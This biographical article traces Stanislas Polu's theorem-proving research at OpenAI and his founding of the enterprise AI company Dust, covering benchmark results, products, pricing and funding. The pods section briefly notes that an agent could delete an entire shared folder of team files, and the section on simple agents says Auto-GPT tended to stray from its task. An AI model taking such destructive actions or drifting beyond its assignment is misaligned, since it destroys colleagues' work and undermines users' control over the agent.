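Retraining uses computing power that could have gone to more searches, so the researchers estimated how well search alone would do on mathlib theorems if it received all the extra computing power. Expert iteration still improved faster. However, they made the estimate by extending a fitted curve rather than doing a full run at the larger budget.

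### What the olympiad scores mean

To prepare the prover for miniF2F, the team added 327 problems formalised by hand. Of these, 302 came from two *Art of Problem Solving* competition textbooks and 25 from the hardest level of MATH. None appeared in miniF2F. The prover eventually solved 100 of the 327, and the researchers thought the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reported a score of 41.2 percent on the validation half of miniF2F, compared with an earlier 29.3 percent, with eight attempts per problem in both cases. The often-quoted 36.6 percent is for the test half, with 64 attempts per problem.

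| Prover | Validation, 8 attempts | Validation, 64 attempts | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-f in Lean | 29.3% | – | 29.2% | – |
| First prover, before the main loop | 35.5% | 41.2% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Expert iteration on mathlib only | 38.3% | 44.1% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| With inequalities and hand-collected problems | 41.2% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

The test half is a better measure of the improvement because it was not used in development. With eight attempts, the gain there was about five points, or 13 problems, compared with the twelve points in the announcement. About half of the twelve-point gain came before the main loop began. The first prover had newer pre-training, a more recent copy of mathlib and a larger search budget than the earlier system.

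The extra problems helped less than a reader of the announcement might expect. With eight attempts per problem, they and the generated inequalities together added about three points on the validation half and 1.5 on the test half. The experiment didn't measure the effect of each set separately. Together, the two sets seem to have helped with some of the hardest problems, since only the prover trained on both solved the two problems adapted from the IMO.

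One of these was Problem 2 from 1964. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, prove that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The prover solved it in one line, by calling nlinarith with the squares of the differences between the sides as hints. It is possible to see why these hints are enough by subtracting the left side from the right and doubling the result:

(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²

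In a triangle, any two sides add up to more than the third, so the first factor in each term is positive. The squares can't be negative, so the sum can't be either. The model had to come up with the squares, which weren't in the problem, and nlinarith found the way to combine them, whereas a student would have had to do both. The other IMO problem was a much weaker version of one from 1961.

### Limits and a faulty example

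Polu and colleagues reported that their prover could rarely chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and that the intermediate results it generated usually did little to change a proof's structure. They described it as "very far from being competitive with the brightest students". Larger models did better per attempt, but a smaller model given more attempts often did better for the same computing power. Even with the model they chose, one full run of expert iteration took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100 chip, with the work spread across many chips.

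The day the announcement came out, a reader found a mistake in one of its examples. The original problem defines f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A and B differ. Bailey (2022) pointed out in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a thread in the Lean chat, that the formal version had f in both definitions. Setting x to 0 then gives A = B, which contradicts the assumption that they differ, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The model's proof used this value of x.

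OpenAI had presented the proof as an example of several steps of reasoning. Polu replied that the proof was still valid for the statement as written, but that the mistake made the problem trivial. He explained that student contractors had formalised the statements and that this wasn't the first such error, and he added a footnote to the announcement. The problem came from the hand-collected set, so the error didn't directly affect the miniF2F scores. But it exposed a weakness of the whole approach, because Lean can accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended.

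### Did Polu lead this work?

Polu was the main researcher on OpenAI's theorem-proving project. He is often described as its leader, but he told Latent Space that the reasoning team had its own manager.

Polu appears to have played the central role, judging by the author lists. He is the only person who co-wrote all four papers, from GPT-f to the 2022 paper. He was first author of the GPT-f and 2022 papers, a position that usually goes to the person who did most of the work. Han was first author of the co-training paper and Zheng of the miniF2F paper. Polu was listed last on both, which often indicates a senior or supervising role. OpenAI's announcement names him first, followed by Han and Sutskever.

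There is less evidence from colleagues. Dos Santos, in *CV*, names Polu as the supervisor of a 2022 internship at OpenAI but gives his title as "Research Engineer". The internship continued the work after the paper, with expert iteration on GPT-3.5 and attempts to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean automatically.

The 2022 paper had three authors besides Polu, Han and Sutskever. Zheng had already worked on miniF2F. Mantas Baksys of Cambridge wrote Lean proofs by hand, including one that the team compared with the model's proof of an AIME problem. He later worked on another prover, Kimina-Prover. Igor Babuschkin was at OpenAI, though the paper doesn't specify his part in the work. He was at DeepMind by the time Polu, Han and colleagues (2023) published the conference version.

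### Where theorem proving stands in late 2026

In 2024, a DeepMind system reached silver-medal level at the IMO. Polu told Latent Space that the result was "mind blowing", because a medal had seemed remote when he was working on the problem, but he saw "nothing too magical" in the method. He thought DeepMind had scaled up reinforcement learning and used autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements, to produce far more training problems. His 2022 paper had proposed replacing manual formalisation with this kind of translation.

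Provers have since solved most of miniF2F. Dos Santos reports that Kimina-Prover, which Polu also co-wrote after leaving OpenAI, raised the best score from 71 to 81 percent with a preview in April 2025, and from 89 to 92 percent with its final version. At the 2025 IMO, Google and OpenAI each reached gold-medal level with 35 points out of 42, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's team used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of Polu's approach, formal verification, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Lean has become more important for checking new research. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten AI-written research results with Lean versions. The company said each was produced for less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't give the number of failed attempts. One result concerned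 quantum parallel repetition, a topic in quantum computing theory that Yuen spent years on as a graduate student, according to *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Han's company, Math, Inc., is now one of several building AI tools to verify proofs, along with Axiom, Harmonic and DeepMind, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*.

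## Leaving OpenAI and building Dust (2022–2026)

Polu left OpenAI in September 2022, partly because he had begun to doubt that anyone could build an artificial mathematician with the technology of the time. He told Sequoia Capital that he saw "a very long slow path forward". He enjoyed OpenAI, which he described to Latent Space as the PhD he had always wanted, but the work was hard. He would search for weeks, find something, and feel excited for 12 seconds before it seemed obvious. He had never particularly wanted a research career.

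GPT-4 prompted Polu to leave OpenAI. The company had been running the model internally for a few months, and he found it extremely useful for everyday tasks, but almost nobody outside OpenAI knew it existed. Even GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already sold to developers, brought in very little money. He concluded that the models were good enough but lacked products built on them.

His other reason was that AI might soon match people at most intellectual work. Machines would then start the next companies, so this was the "last train" for founders. Polu admits that the two reasons contradict each other, since one assumes slow progress and the other fast, but both favored starting a company immediately.

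The gold-medal results at the 2025 olympiad undercut his doubts about mathematics. Despite those doubts, he was still "extremely bullish" on combining language models with formal proof in the interview, which Sequoia Capital published in November 2024, and he later worked on Kimina-Prover.

Leaving OpenAI may have cost him a lot of money. Summify's *The Model-Agnostic AI Platform Betting That No Single Lab Will Win*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 interview, reports that the OpenAI stock options he gave up were at one point worth more than all of Dust. The summary gives no amount or date, so the claim calls for some caution.

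### Starting again with Hubert

Polu started Dust as a software project in 2022, and it became a company in February 2023, according to The Next Web's *Dust raises $40M to push enterprise AI past the single-player era*. He and Hubert met at Stanford in 2007, according to the same article, but Hubert's conference biography implies they met about two years earlier.

After Stripe, Hubert had been chief product officer at Alan. He had worked with older predictive software for about ten years, on fraud and customer onboarding at Stripe and on healthcare claims, but language models were new to him. He became Dust's chief executive. MLOps Community lists Polu as chief technology officer in one place and software engineer in another.

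Polu says he was "knee-deep into AI" when he and Hubert started Dust, while Hubert concentrated on the product. They set priorities together. Dust keeps a ranked list of its current projects, and any employee who wants to change it can call both founders into a discussion. Their designer, Ed, noticed that AI scared non-technical users and pushed for friendlier wording, such as "instructions" instead of "system prompt".

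### The developer tool and XP1

In late 2022, the people interested in language models were mostly researchers and a few early engineers. Polu thought selling a product to large companies was almost inconceivable, so he built a tool for developers.

It came from a lesson Polu had learned in research. A workflow adjusted until it works on one example will probably fail on others, so he wanted developers to test about a dozen at once. Suppose a workflow reads a customer's email, finds the relevant policy and drafts a reply. Twelve emails produce 36 outputs, which are hard to read when they run together in a text console. Dust displayed them in a web interface, where the developer could open any step and see what the model had written.

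Polu says LangChain, a rival framework, beat Dust soundly. Latent Space's hosts thought LangChain had concentrated on winning over a broad community of developers, and Dust on its interface. It probably also helped that programmers could use LangChain directly in their own code. Later versions of Dust kept the original tool's common system for calling different vendors' models.

By January 2023, people could sign up for the second product, XP1, a browser extension that could summarise a news article or extract data from a LinkedIn page. Polu had to use a small model from the ChatGPT family, which he found frustrating after GPT-4. He chose tasks the model could already do and expected the product to improve as better models came out.

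He calls XP1 an experiment and doesn't explain why the team moved on. One likely reason is that much of what employees need is in their company's internal documents and messages, rather than on the web page they have open.

### Assistants that use company data

Dust had eight employees by September 2023, when De Novellis (2023) profiled Hubert in *FF Rising Stars*. It was selling to companies that wanted to use language models with their own information.

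Many consultants were advising such companies to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data. Polu persuaded Hubert that this was usually a mistake, because it was expensive and a company would have to keep repeating it. Dust instead searched the company's documents when an employee asked a question and gave the relevant passages to the model. This let the model use recent documents and let the company control which ones each employee's assistant could read.

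An employee created an assistant by writing instructions in ordinary English and choosing its tools, such as document search or a database query. Dust's staff had one that read a week of messages in a Slack channel and made a table of technical incidents for their weekly meeting.

Most of the difficult work was connecting Dust to other software. Notion, a workplace app, has "databases" that may contain numbers or long passages of text, and Dust had to tell them apart because a model has to search each kind differently. Salesforce was even harder because every customer organises it differently, and Dust didn't yet support it directly in 2024.

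Hubert's best example of the benefits was a customer expanding into a new country. Its assistants compared businesses' websites with incorporation documents in a foreign language, and he said they saved 8,000 hours a year. The customer's technology chief estimated the saving at more than 600 hours a month. But the customer had first given the assistants to three people, and 200 hours a month each is more than a full-time job. The estimate must therefore include work the company would otherwise have had to hire people to do, or time saved by employees who started using the assistants later.

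### Pods

These assistants mostly worked with one person at a time. SiliconANGLE's *Multiplayer AI startup Dust raises $40M to help enterprises move beyond isolated* (2026) gives the example of a salesperson who spends an hour researching a customer with AI and an engineer who repeats the research the next day with another agent.

Polu expects this to matter more as agents take on longer tasks. In June 2026 he told MLOps Community that they could handle about half a day's work, mostly in coding. One person can supervise that, but a week's work usually involves several people. Dust had therefore released "pods", which group people, agents and conversations with a shared folder of files. Each conversation also has its own folder, and an agent can move finished files from there to the shared one.

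Dust prepares its Tuesday team meeting this way:

1. On Monday morning, someone starts an agent, which creates a pod with a separate conversation for each slide.
2. The agent collects the latest figures, drafts each slide and asks the person responsible what to add.
3. At about noon on Tuesday, it reminds anyone who hasn't finished.
4. Two hours before the meeting, it combines the slides into one presentation.

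Polu had described a similar goal in 2024, when Dust's separate assistants made only the tables and graphs. In the new version, people still decide what to present but no longer have to keep asking each other for slides.

Pods were still a little rough in June. Users couldn't browse earlier versions of a file, although the storage system kept them, and an agent could delete the whole shared folder. Polu didn't think agents did this often.

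Customers often ask why they shouldn't just use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Polu answers that Cowork runs on one person's computer, which makes it hard to share. He also thinks Dust gives companies better control over data and tools, and it lets them choose between vendors' models. Dust's advantage in sharing may not last. Polu thinks AI labs will obviously host coding sessions online so that colleagues can resume them, and they could do the same for office work.

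### Simple agents and a general product

In 2024 Dust favoured agents that followed a short script. Auto-GPT, an experimental program that let a model plan its own work, was exciting but tended to stray from its task. Polu found that models made mistakes when he gave them a vague goal and 16 tools, but worked well with precise instructions. Ordinary office teams could also understand a small agent.

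David Luan, who had also worked at OpenAI, co-founded the startup Adept at about the same time. Adept raised a lot of money and trained its own model. Luan wanted simulated environments in which agents could practise, and was much keener than Polu on agents that click through software as a person would. Polu thought agents should use APIs wherever they existed. He joked that if the future meant watching an agent click on things, he would hit his computer. He accepted that many public websites had no suitable API, and that software companies that charged per user might prefer people to do the clicking.

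Scripts made sense for the models of 2024 but became less necessary as models improved. By 2026 Polu thought the best way to search company data was to give an agent the same tools a person would have and let it look around, even though this took longer.

Dust's bet on a general product has lasted better, though it makes the software hard to sell. A law firm immediately understands a product for lawyers, but with Dust, Polu says, customers ask "yes, but for what?" Konstantine Buhler, Dust's investor at Sequoia, spent about six months asking what the product's main use was. Dust now helps new customers choose a couple of uses to start with. Polu says usage typically grows slowly, then suddenly spreads to about 70 percent of a customer's staff, by which point the original uses hardly matter.

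Hubert argues that a specialized product would never have reached the junior employee who found the 8,000-hour saving. Buhler came round to seeing Dust as more like a spreadsheet, which people adapt to jobs its makers never imagined. But specialized products could still take the most valuable of those jobs, and the AI laboratories have started making such products. In May 2026, Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial services.

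### Relying on other companies' models

Polu and Hubert decided early not to train a model. Their slogan was "No GPUs before PMF", meaning they wouldn't buy computing power for training before they had product-market fit (good evidence that customers wanted what they were building). Hubert thought training a model would risk a lot of money before they knew what customers would use it for.

They also correctly expected several laboratories to compete, so they let customers switch between vendors. OpenAI's models were Dust's original default, but by 2024 many users had moved to Anthropic's Claude and stayed with it.

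Dust depends on companies that also compete with it, and it can't control what they charge. Polu said in 2024 that successful AI companies might eventually need to adapt models themselves, because the model is such a large part of the product.

The cost became a serious problem after models improved in late 2025. Dust had charged a flat price, which Polu compared to a buffet, to encourage people to use it as much as they liked. He had assumed models would get cheaper, but the flat price became unsustainable. In 2026 Dust began moving to credits, which tie a customer's bill to its usage.

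Some rough arithmetic shows why. Anthropic's customer story *Dust aide les entreprises à créer des agents basés sur l'IA exploitables* reports that Dust cut its overall spending on models by 18 percent, or about $10,000 a day, through better prompt caching (reusing the model's earlier work on repeated text). If both figures are right, Dust was still spending about $45,000 a day afterwards, or more than $16 million a year. That is around $30 a month per active user, based on the user numbers Dust reported in May 2026.

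Credits also let Dust offer expensive new models without losing money on them. But a general product needs employees to experiment, and they may experiment less when every attempt costs something. I think Polu's original argument for buffet pricing still describes that problem correctly, even if Dust could no longer afford that pricing.

The founders also made Dust's code public, which Polu says they did "because we can and it's fun". Customers' security teams can inspect it, and users can watch developers fix a bug they have reported. Public code makes weaknesses easier to find, both for attackers and for friendly researchers. Anyone can also copy Dust, but Polu thinks its value lies mainly in the people who will keep improving it. Dust did not become a community project like LangChain, and one of Latent Space's hosts hadn't known the code was public.

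### Funding and users

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed | €5 million | Sequoia |
| June 2024 | Series A | $16 million | Sequoia |
| May 2026 | Series B | $40 million | Abstract and Sequoia |

The seed investors included Connect Ventures and Seedcamp, which had both backed the founders' first company. Jean-Charles Samuelian and Charles Gorintin of Alan also invested, as did Olivier Pomel of the software company Datadog. Datadog, which uses Dust, joined the 2026 round. According to Summify, Polu found that round harder to raise because the large AI laboratories were taking so much investment.

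All the main usage figures come from the company. In 2024 Polu said that 60 to 70 percent of employees at Dust's enterprise customers used it every week, and that daily use reached 88 percent at the most active customer. In May 2026 Dust reported more than 3,000 customer organisations, 300,000 agents and 70 percent weekly use. It also said it had lost no customers in 2025. That would be remarkable across so many organisations, and the claim may cover only larger contracts.

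The number of users is less clear. The Next Web reported 41,000 monthly users in April 2026, while the company's press release gave 51,000 in May (*Dust raises $40M to make AI multiplayer inside the enterprise*, Venture Capital Access Online, 2026). Dust may have grown quickly, or one figure may be wrong. Even the higher figure is only about 17 users per organisation, so most customers must be small or use Dust in only a few teams.

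Customers' estimates of the time Dust saves them vary widely. A sales team of 46 at Vanta, a security software company, estimated that it saved more than 400 hours a week, or almost nine hours per person. Qonto, a French financial company with more than 1,000 daily users, estimated 50,000 hours a year, or about an hour a week per user. Dust did not disclose its revenue.

### Changing forecasts

Polu's yearly predictions about AI have often been too optimistic. For 2024 he predicted a major breakthrough in reasoning and an open model that would briefly take the lead, but neither had happened when he spoke to Sequoia. He thought reasoning had barely improved since OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and he expected "a pretty tough period" for the industry. He thought that if progress stopped, everyone would eventually be able to train a good model, and using one would become very cheap.

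He then became too pessimistic about AI progress and, according to Summify, later admitted he had been wrong about when it would level off. In 2026 he still expected a limit, perhaps in a year or perhaps in a hundred, but he no longer thought prices would collapse soon afterwards, because demand had grown so much that companies with enough computing power could keep charging high prices. He also talked less as if this were the last chance to start a company. Even if models stopped improving, he expected work to change completely within ten years, leaving plenty of opportunities for new companies.

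Polu now plans only three to six months ahead at Dust, because of what he calls "the fog of AI". Stripe's employees could work towards the same simple goal for years, but every time Dust's team tried to predict what its product would look like in a year, the prediction turned out wrong because of new models.

In 2023 he predicted the first billion-dollar company with only one person, and thought someone might already have started it. A year later he reasoned that such a company would grow so fast that people should have noticed it. He blamed the delay on a lack of tools like Dust, an explanation that served his commercial interest. Dust had 25 employees by then, and he had more confidence in billion-dollar companies with 20 engineers.
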